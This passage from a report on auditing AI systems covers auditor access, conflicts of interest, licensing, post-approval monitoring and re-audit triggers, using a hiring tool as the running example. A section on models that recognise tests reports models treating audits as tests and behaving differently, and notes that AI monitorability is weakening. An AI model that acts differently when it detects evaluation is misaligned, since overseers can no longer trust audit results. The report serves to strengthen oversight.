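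Auditors can also be hacked. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group accessed sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

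Casper and colleagues argue that a developer can reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to roughly the level it already accepts from its own staff. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and sign the same kind of confidentiality agreement as employees. Employees may even be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

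Remote access is also possible. The developer could give auditors a mock model and mock data for writing and debugging their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. Alternatively, an interface could let auditors run almost any analysis without copying the weights. Such an interface is hard to secure because some harmless-looking results, such as the products of weights and activations, may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests, with a third party settling the dispute.

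A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner, and it can produce a signed statement of which program it ran. The hiring tool's supplier would load its ranking model into the enclave, and the auditor would load 2,000 encrypted CVs. A program that both had inspected would score the CVs and release only the number of people scored and the number recommended in each of the two groups. This would keep the model hidden from the auditor and the CVs hidden from the supplier. Both would have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken enclaves before.

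Cryptographic proofs rely less on trusted hardware. The supplier publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the auditor that the committed model gave a certain score to a certain CV but discloses nothing else about the model. If every later score came with such a proof, the supplier could not quietly replace the audited model. Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the score, so the method suits a small ranking model better than the underlying large language model.

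Neither technique can show that the data are complete, and nor can a hash. A program agreed in advance also checks only what somebody thought to check. It could not have replaced METR's interviews or alerted METR to the difference between the two versions of the risk report. When the evidence is documents and conversations, a company could instead let a second evaluator examine the same material and publish whether it agrees with the first.

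### What companies do with the findings

Access is of limited use if the company ignores what the auditor finds. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of companies' responses to such findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on the most advanced models between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

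| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a named model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

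The researchers found no documented company response that qualified for 86% of the significant findings. A response qualified only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it with the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

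The definition is strict. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would be counted among the 154, so the figure is not the share of faults that companies left unrepaired. The researchers also had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate. Even so, a silent repair does not help a customer who wants to know whether a reported fault still exists. The Belfer Center's researchers recommend formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in medicine, transport and finance. For the hiring tool, a contract could require the supplier to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date and let the auditor repeat the test.

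### When the audited party pays

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to please it. How strong that reason is depends on the fees at stake and the risk of being caught. Suppose an auditor expects another €160,000 in fees from a supplier over the next four years, and believes a bad report would carry a 50% chance of losing them. Reporting honestly that the system is bad then has an expected cost of €80,000. If a false report would lose the auditor €500,000 in business when detected, but the chance of detection is 5%, the expected cost of lying is only €25,000. Raising the chance of detection to 20% would raise that cost to €100,000 and make honesty the better financial choice.

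Few auditors will be this calculating, but an auditor can be biased without committing fraud. They can choose the more flattering of two fairness measures, accept a convenient dataset or describe a serious fault mildly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite a study that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

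Duflo and colleagues also ran a trial that removed the conflict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules already included safeguards. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

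The two-year trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned half the factories in each region to a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee that covered the work |
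| Checks | Very little oversight | An independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Many of the false readings under the usual system were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. Average pollution from factories under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the usual one, mainly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so accurate reports put those factories at the greatest risk.

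The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. An employer or a city that adopted only random assignment might not get the same result. Non-experimental evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The closest match in AI is a narrow, repeatable audit like the one New York requires for hiring tools. Many employers need it every year, they choose and pay the auditor, and a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same records. The state comptroller's office did something similar when it reviewed the city's checks and found many more potential violations than the city had. But New York sets no legal limit for impact ratios like the one for pollution readings, so an accurate report of a low ratio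 would put less pressure on an employer.

The trial is a weaker guide to audits of the most advanced models. METR could not have answered its question about Anthropic with a standard measurement, and a second team might disagree with its answer in good faith, which makes it hard to pay auditors for accuracy. Few companies build these models, and few organisations can evaluate them, so an auditor assigned at random may lack the right expertise. The conflict of interest still applies, because even an unpaid evaluator can depend on the company for access and may hesitate to publish a harsh report if it hopes to be invited back.

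### Who should appoint and license auditors

AI companies generally support outside assessment but prefer to choose who does it and when. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, to be used "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls them critical to safety and recommends ways to design them. Anthropic selects its own evaluators. Under its criteria, they need expertise in testing advanced models and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. The White House accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor. This arrangement can start quickly, and developers are more likely to open their systems to people they trust. However, developers may also avoid evaluators they expect to be critical.

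Government evaluators have a different claim to independence. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that outside evaluations gain legitimacy when the evaluator has no conflict of interest, including in choosing which risks to study. That choice matters because a company could commission an excellent audit of a risk it expects to do well on. But a government may have its own conflicts if it uses the models or wants its country's companies to succeed.

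Civil society groups want auditors to be more independent of the companies they audit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for committing to outside audits, but finds that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

Supporters of a professional body usually point to financial accounting. In the United States, anyone who audits a listed company must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can investigate auditors and fine them, and the law restricts conflicts of interest. California's planned register of AI auditors is a step towards such a body. A professional body could exclude incompetent auditors and enforce common standards, but licensing auditors does not change who pays them. Gujarat's auditors were already certified, and in the usual system they still falsely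 reported almost three in ten readings as within the limit.

A licensing law should also allow people to audit without a client. *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's investigations needed no company's permission, and they led to some of the clearest results of any AI audits. If only licensed firms could test a product and publish the results, the law might reduce scrutiny of companies.

Licensing, appointing and paying auditors can be divided among institutions. For hiring tools, a professional body could license auditors, and the city could assign one to each employer at random and pay a fixed fee from a charge on the tools' suppliers. The city could then have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the audits. For the most advanced models, a regulator could approve a short list of evaluators and give them a legal right to the evidence they need. The company being evaluated could object to a person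 with a conflict of interest, but it could not replace an evaluator because it disliked the last report.

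## Monitoring after approval and deciding when to audit again

Even an auditor whom the company cannot replace can only describe the system as it was during the audit. Suppose the hiring tool's supplier has removed the employment-gap filter and retrained the model, which now passes 50% of group A and 42% of group B. Recruiters interview the same share of passing applicants from each group, so the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.84, and the auditors approve the tool. Several ordinary events could make that approval outdated.

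### Why an approval expires

The applicants may change. If a large local firm closes, more applicants will have a gap in their employment history, and a model that penalises gaps will reject more people even though nobody has altered it. Applicants also adapt to the tool, for example by copying phrases from the job advertisement once they learn that this raises their scores. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that tests before release offer only a narrow view of a system, partly because data and user behaviour change.

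The software may change too. The supplier might retrain its ranking model every month, and the developer of the underlying language model might update it without telling anyone. Scores can also change if the supplier rewrites the prompt (its standing instructions to the language model) or connects the model to a new tool, such as web search. To detect unannounced updates, the supplier can score the same 200 CVs every night. If about four recommendations normally differ from one night to the next, but 30 differ one night, something has probably changed, even if the version number is the same.

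Staff habits also change. Recruiters who read every CV in the first month may read only the top twenty by the sixth. If an auditor planted errors in the first month to test how carefully the recruiters checked, the results would no longer reflect how they work.

### Models that recognise a test

An approval can be wrong from the first day if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. For example, a language model might give two CVs that differ only in name the same score because it detects the test, but still treat real applicants unequally.

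Developers now report signs of such recognition in their system cards, which describe a model's tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge concluded that in 43% of transcripts from automated audits, the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

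*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an AI agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

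An auditor should therefore try to hide both that a test is a test and what it measures. For the hiring tool, the auditor could mix test CVs with real ones, submit the two CVs in each pair weeks apart, and compare the results with selection rates for real applicants. The auditor should also report what kind of recognition they checked for. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they omit this information.

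Evidence from real use is less affected by the problem. OpenAI has developed a method that uses recent traffic to predict how often a new model will misbehave, but the company acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get such data because users' conversations are private. The employer, however, holds its own past applications and could let an auditor run them through each new version.

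The UK AI Security Institute tracks how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. An organisation that relies on a monitor should retest it whenever the model changes.

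### Monitoring as a loop

For the hiring tool, monitoring could follow six steps.

1. Choose the outcomes to track. The employer counts how many applicants from each group enter and leave every stage, and also records overrides and complaints.
2. Fix the expected distribution, using results from the period that the auditors examined.
3. Compare new results with it at regular intervals.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit set in advance.
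5. Investigate whether the applicants, the data, the software or the staff have changed.
6. Restrict or withdraw the tool if the change is harmful, or if the investigation takes too long. After a repair and a new audit, start again with a new expected distribution.

The second step matters because a moving reference can hide slow changes. Suppose the employer compares each month's impact ratio with the previous month's and investigates any fall of more than 0.02. The ratio could drop by 0.01 a month, from 0.84 to 0.72 in a year, without triggering an investigation. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend holding the reference fixed during each monitoring period and keeping the old version for auditors whenever someone updates it.

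They also propose responding in stages, from closer monitoring to reduced authority, isolation and finally shutdown. In the hiring case, recruiters might first read a sample of the CVs that the tool rejected. If the problem persisted, the tool could lose the power to reject anyone but still suggest what order to read the CVs in. The last stage would be to withdraw the tool.

OpenAI describes going through much of this loop with a model designed for long tasks. After incidents during internal use, the company paused access, built new tests from the failures it observed, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. It reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use.

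### Comparing observed decisions with expected ones

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a statistic for the third step, M<sub>2</sub>, which measures how closely observed decisions match the expected distribution. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the observed share of decisions in category i, q<sub>i</sub> the expected share, and m<sub>i</sub> the midpoint between them, (p<sub>i</sub> + q<sub>i</sub>)/2. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

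JS = ½ Σ p<sub>i</sub> log(p<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ q<sub>i</sub> log(q<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 (about 0.693) if they have no category in common. Dividing by log 2 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 makes a high value mean close agreement:

M<sub>2</sub> = 1 − JS/log 2.

Suppose the employer tracks three outcomes, with these shares in round numbers.

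| Outcome | Expected | Observed | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the tool | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Rejected by the recruiter | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Interviewed | 30% | 20% | 25% |

The first sum in the formula is 0.0227 and the second is 0.0211, so JS is 0.0219 and M<sub>2</sub> is 1 − 0.0219/0.693, or 0.968. This is close to 1, the value for perfect agreement, even though the tool now rejects 70% of applicants instead of 50%. The employer therefore has to base the alarm threshold on how much M<sub>2</sub> varies when nothing has changed. With samples of 400 decisions, chance alone would take M<sub>2</sub> below 0.997 only about one time in twenty, so 0.968 should clearly trigger the alarm.

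De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared M<sub>2</sub> with a monitor that tracked only how often prohibited decisions occurred. They ran 200 simulated episodes, half with drift and half without. Each episode had 300 steps, and at each step the monitors sampled 400 decisions in eight categories, one of which was prohibited. The researchers set both monitors to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of the episodes without drift. M<sub>2</sub> warned a median of 65 steps before prohibited decisions passed the 10% limit, compared with 12 steps for the other monitor.

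Much of that advantage comes from how the researchers constructed the drift. For the first 70 steps, decisions moved only among the permitted categories, so the other monitor had nothing to detect. Prohibited decisions began to increase only after that. A longer first phase would have given M<sub>2</sub> a longer lead, and drift that began with prohibited decisions would have removed this head start. Both monitors eventually separated the drifted episodes from the others perfectly. The researchers have not yet compared M<sub>2</sub> with simpler, older drift-detection methods, such as cumulative-sum tests, which add up small deviations over time.

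M<sub>2</sub> also fails to detect any harm that leaves the tracked shares unchanged. At approval, the hiring tool passed 4,000 of 8,000 applicants from group A and 840 of 2,000 from group B, for a total of 4,840. If it later passed 4,240 from group A and 600 from group B, the total would be the same. M<sub>2</sub> would be exactly 1 if it tracked the overall pass rate, but the impact ratio would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.57.

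Splitting the categories by group helps only a little. With four categories (passed and rejected, for each group), M<sub>2</sub> falls only to 0.997, and in a sample of 400 decisions chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in ten. The employer should therefore also track each group's selection rate directly.

### Monitoring fairness with stated uncertainty

A selection rate from a few weeks of applications is an estimate. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should estimate the risk that a system is breaking a limit, rather than only report whether it passed or failed. The paper has no experiments, but it points to a method from *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025).

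The method builds on conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The sets are large enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If the hiring tool sorted applicants into "strong", "possible" and "weak", an uncertain case might get both "strong" and "possible". Conformal fairness compares how often a favourable label, here "strong", appears in the sets for each group.

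Suppose the auditor has n past applicants from a group, and the label appears in k of their sets. The method puts the probability that it will appear for the next applicant between

k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1).

If the label appears for 500 of 999 applicants from group A, the range is 50.0% to 50.1%. If it appears for 84 of 199 from group B, the range is 42.0% to 42.5%. The largest gap between the two ranges is 8.1 percentage points, so the tool would pass a limit of 10 points and fail a limit of 5.

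These ranges describe an average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn, not the margin of error for this one. The usual 95% margin for group B's rate would be about 7 points either way, and an auditor should report that too, especially for small groups. When the researchers divided people by both region and gender, some of their samples had fewer than a few hundred people, well below the 1,000 that earlier work recommends, and the measured gap slightly exceeded its limit of 0.1.

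The method can also adjust a model's sets to meet a limit. On US census data with nine racial groups, it raised the worst ratio between groups from below 0.40 to about 0.79. But the average set grew from about 2.2 to 2.7 of the four possible income bands, so the model became fairer on this measure partly by giving vaguer answers.

Employers benefit because the method needs group labels for the audit sample but not for each new applicant. However, it assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This assumption can fail if, for example, a nearby firm closes and different people start applying. The auditor then needs a new sample, and needs a separate monitor to detect such changes. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when changes are harmful. It also helps diagnose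 the cause by distinguishing inputs unlike any seen before from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

### When group data are missing

Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and some employers never ask. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys alternatives, including inferring groups from other data, letting a third party hold the demographic data, and training a model to do better on whichever cases it handles worst. For monitoring, a third party that returns only group totals seems the most useful, because inferring groups from names or addresses adds errors. The employer should also track how many people leave the question blank, since a change in who answers can be mistaken for a change in the tool.

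An audit's recommendations can change between runs even when no demographic data is missing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that chose among several methods of reducing unfairness. Rerunning the audit with complete race and sex labels and a different random seed changed the recommended method in 53.8% of comparisons, while hiding some or all of the labels changed it in 37.3%. Tomar concludes that an audit should publish the rate of change with complete labels as a baseline beside each rate it reports for missing labels.

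The comparison does not show that missing labels are harmless. The reruns also drew different records, which increased their variation. More importantly, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods being compared and still used them to measure the results, which a real employer with missing labels could not do.

In the same experiments, one method that sets a separate cut-off for each group often narrowed the gap by race or sex while making the model less accurate for everyone. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. An employer that monitors only the gaps would miss this decline, so it should also track each group's error rates.

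### Reconstructing what an agent did

Some harms are too rare to affect any distribution. Suppose one of the employer's AI agents emails an applicant's medical details to a recruiter who has no right to see them. The auditor needs to reconstruct that single action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for doing so.

| Condition | What the auditor asks | How the employer's record could fall short |
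|---|---|---|
| **Action recoverability** | What did the agent do? | It lists the email but not the text or the recipient |
| **Lifecycle coverage** | In what context? | It leaves out an earlier draft that a safety check blocked |
| **Policy checkability** | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for whether a person approved the email |
| **Responsibility attribution** | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email but not the one that supplied the details |
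| **Evidence integrity** | Can anyone trust the record? | The operator can edit it without leaving a trace |

Each condition has measures, such as the share of relevant actions in the record and the share of rules that the record is detailed enough to check. Even with a long log, an auditor cannot tell whether an agent complied with a rule requiring human approval if no entry records whether anyone approved the action. Signed logs, which Ghanem and Al-Bander include in their proposed grades of independence, address only the last condition.

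One of the three kinds of evidence that Nian and colleagues offer is a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Most involved tools that accepted unchecked input from a language model. These security flaws suggest that the records may be unreliable, but they do not directly measure any of the five conditions.

The second test used a program that writes a signed record and checks each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model usually takes to respond. The program met four of the conditions but could only partly trace responsibility, because it recorded the agent that acted but not the full chain of agents behind it.

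The third test concerned missing logs. The researchers hid statistical signals in each agent's text and used them to attribute 82% to 87% of the words or word fragments to the right agent. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, this method was only 21% to 24% accurate, compared with at most 4% for other methods, so it is a poor substitute for a log.

All three tests used the researchers' own tools, and nobody has yet put a working system through a complete audit of this kind. But the checking program is fast, which weakens the objection that keeping good records would slow agents down too much.

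### Re-audit triggers for the hiring tool

Monitoring can show that something has changed, but the organisations still need to agree which earlier findings the change puts in doubt. A re-audit trigger is a change or measurement, named in advance, that reopens an earlier finding. The table lists possible triggers and deadlines for the hiring tool. No standard prescribes these deadlines, and the employer would have to write them into its contract with the supplier.

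| Trigger | Findings it reopens | Who is told | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the ranking model | The model's fairness, explanations and stability, and the ratio for the whole process | The lead auditor and the employer | Before release |
| The language model's developer updates it, or the nightly CV test suggests an unannounced update | All findings about the ranking model | The supplier, the employer and the lead auditor | Within one working day |
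| The supplier changes a prompt, a tool or an agent's permissions | Explanations, privacy, and what agents can do together | The lead auditor and the data protection officer | Before release |
| The supplier changes the parser or adds a filter | Every finding that relies on the processed CVs | Owners of those findings | Before release |
| The employer starts hiring in a new region or occupation | Selection rates, error rates and stability | The supplier and the lead auditor | Before the first applicants are scored |
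| Recruiters' override rate or reading time changes by more than a set amount | Human oversight and the ratio for the whole process | The compliance officer | Within a week |
| The impact ratio for the whole process falls below 0.8 by more than chance would explain | Fairness at every stage | The manager who can suspend the tool | The same day |
| An applicant makes a credible complaint, or an agent discloses private data | The findings that the incident contradicts | The manager and the lead auditor | The same day |
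| The model shows signs of recognising the auditor's tests | Every finding based on those tests | The lead auditor | Before anyone relies on the findings again |
| A year passes without a full audit | A sample of findings from every layer | All the auditors | On a fixed date |

Most of these triggers do not require a complete audit. If recruiters start reading CVs more quickly, the auditor can repeat the planted-error test without examining the training data again. A new filter would reopen many more findings, as the employment-gap filter did.

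The supplier has a reason to describe a large change as a small one, especially if a new audit would delay a release. The contract should therefore specify which changes trigger a new audit, such as any new set of model weights, rather than let the supplier decide whether a change is significant. The nightly CV test gives the employer some protection if the supplier or the language model's developer fails to report a change.

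### False alarms and cost

Checking more often produces more false alarms. If the employer checks one measure every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. With ten measures, it should expect 26 false alarms a year. Investigating each one for two days would take 52 working days, and staff might begin to dismiss alarms without looking into them.

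One remedy is a monitor whose false-alarm risk stays low however long it runs. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes methods that work like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. A monitor that raises an alarm only at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over its whole life, rather than 5% each week. However, it can be slower to detect real changes. With one earlier method of this kind, the median delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 unchanged cases.

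The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm matters little if the first response is to have recruiters read more CVs, but it is serious if the response is to withdraw the tool. Withdrawal can also do harm if the alternative is worse, as Amsterdam found when it returned welfare screening to caseworkers who had their own biases.

Delay also harms applicants. With 10,000 applicants a year, about 38 people from group B apply each week. If a retrained model passed 30% of them instead of 42%, the employer would need about four weeks of data before the drop reached three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. By then, about 18 people from group B would have lost the opportunity to reach a recruiter. The supplier could have found the same fault before release by running the new model on last year's applications.
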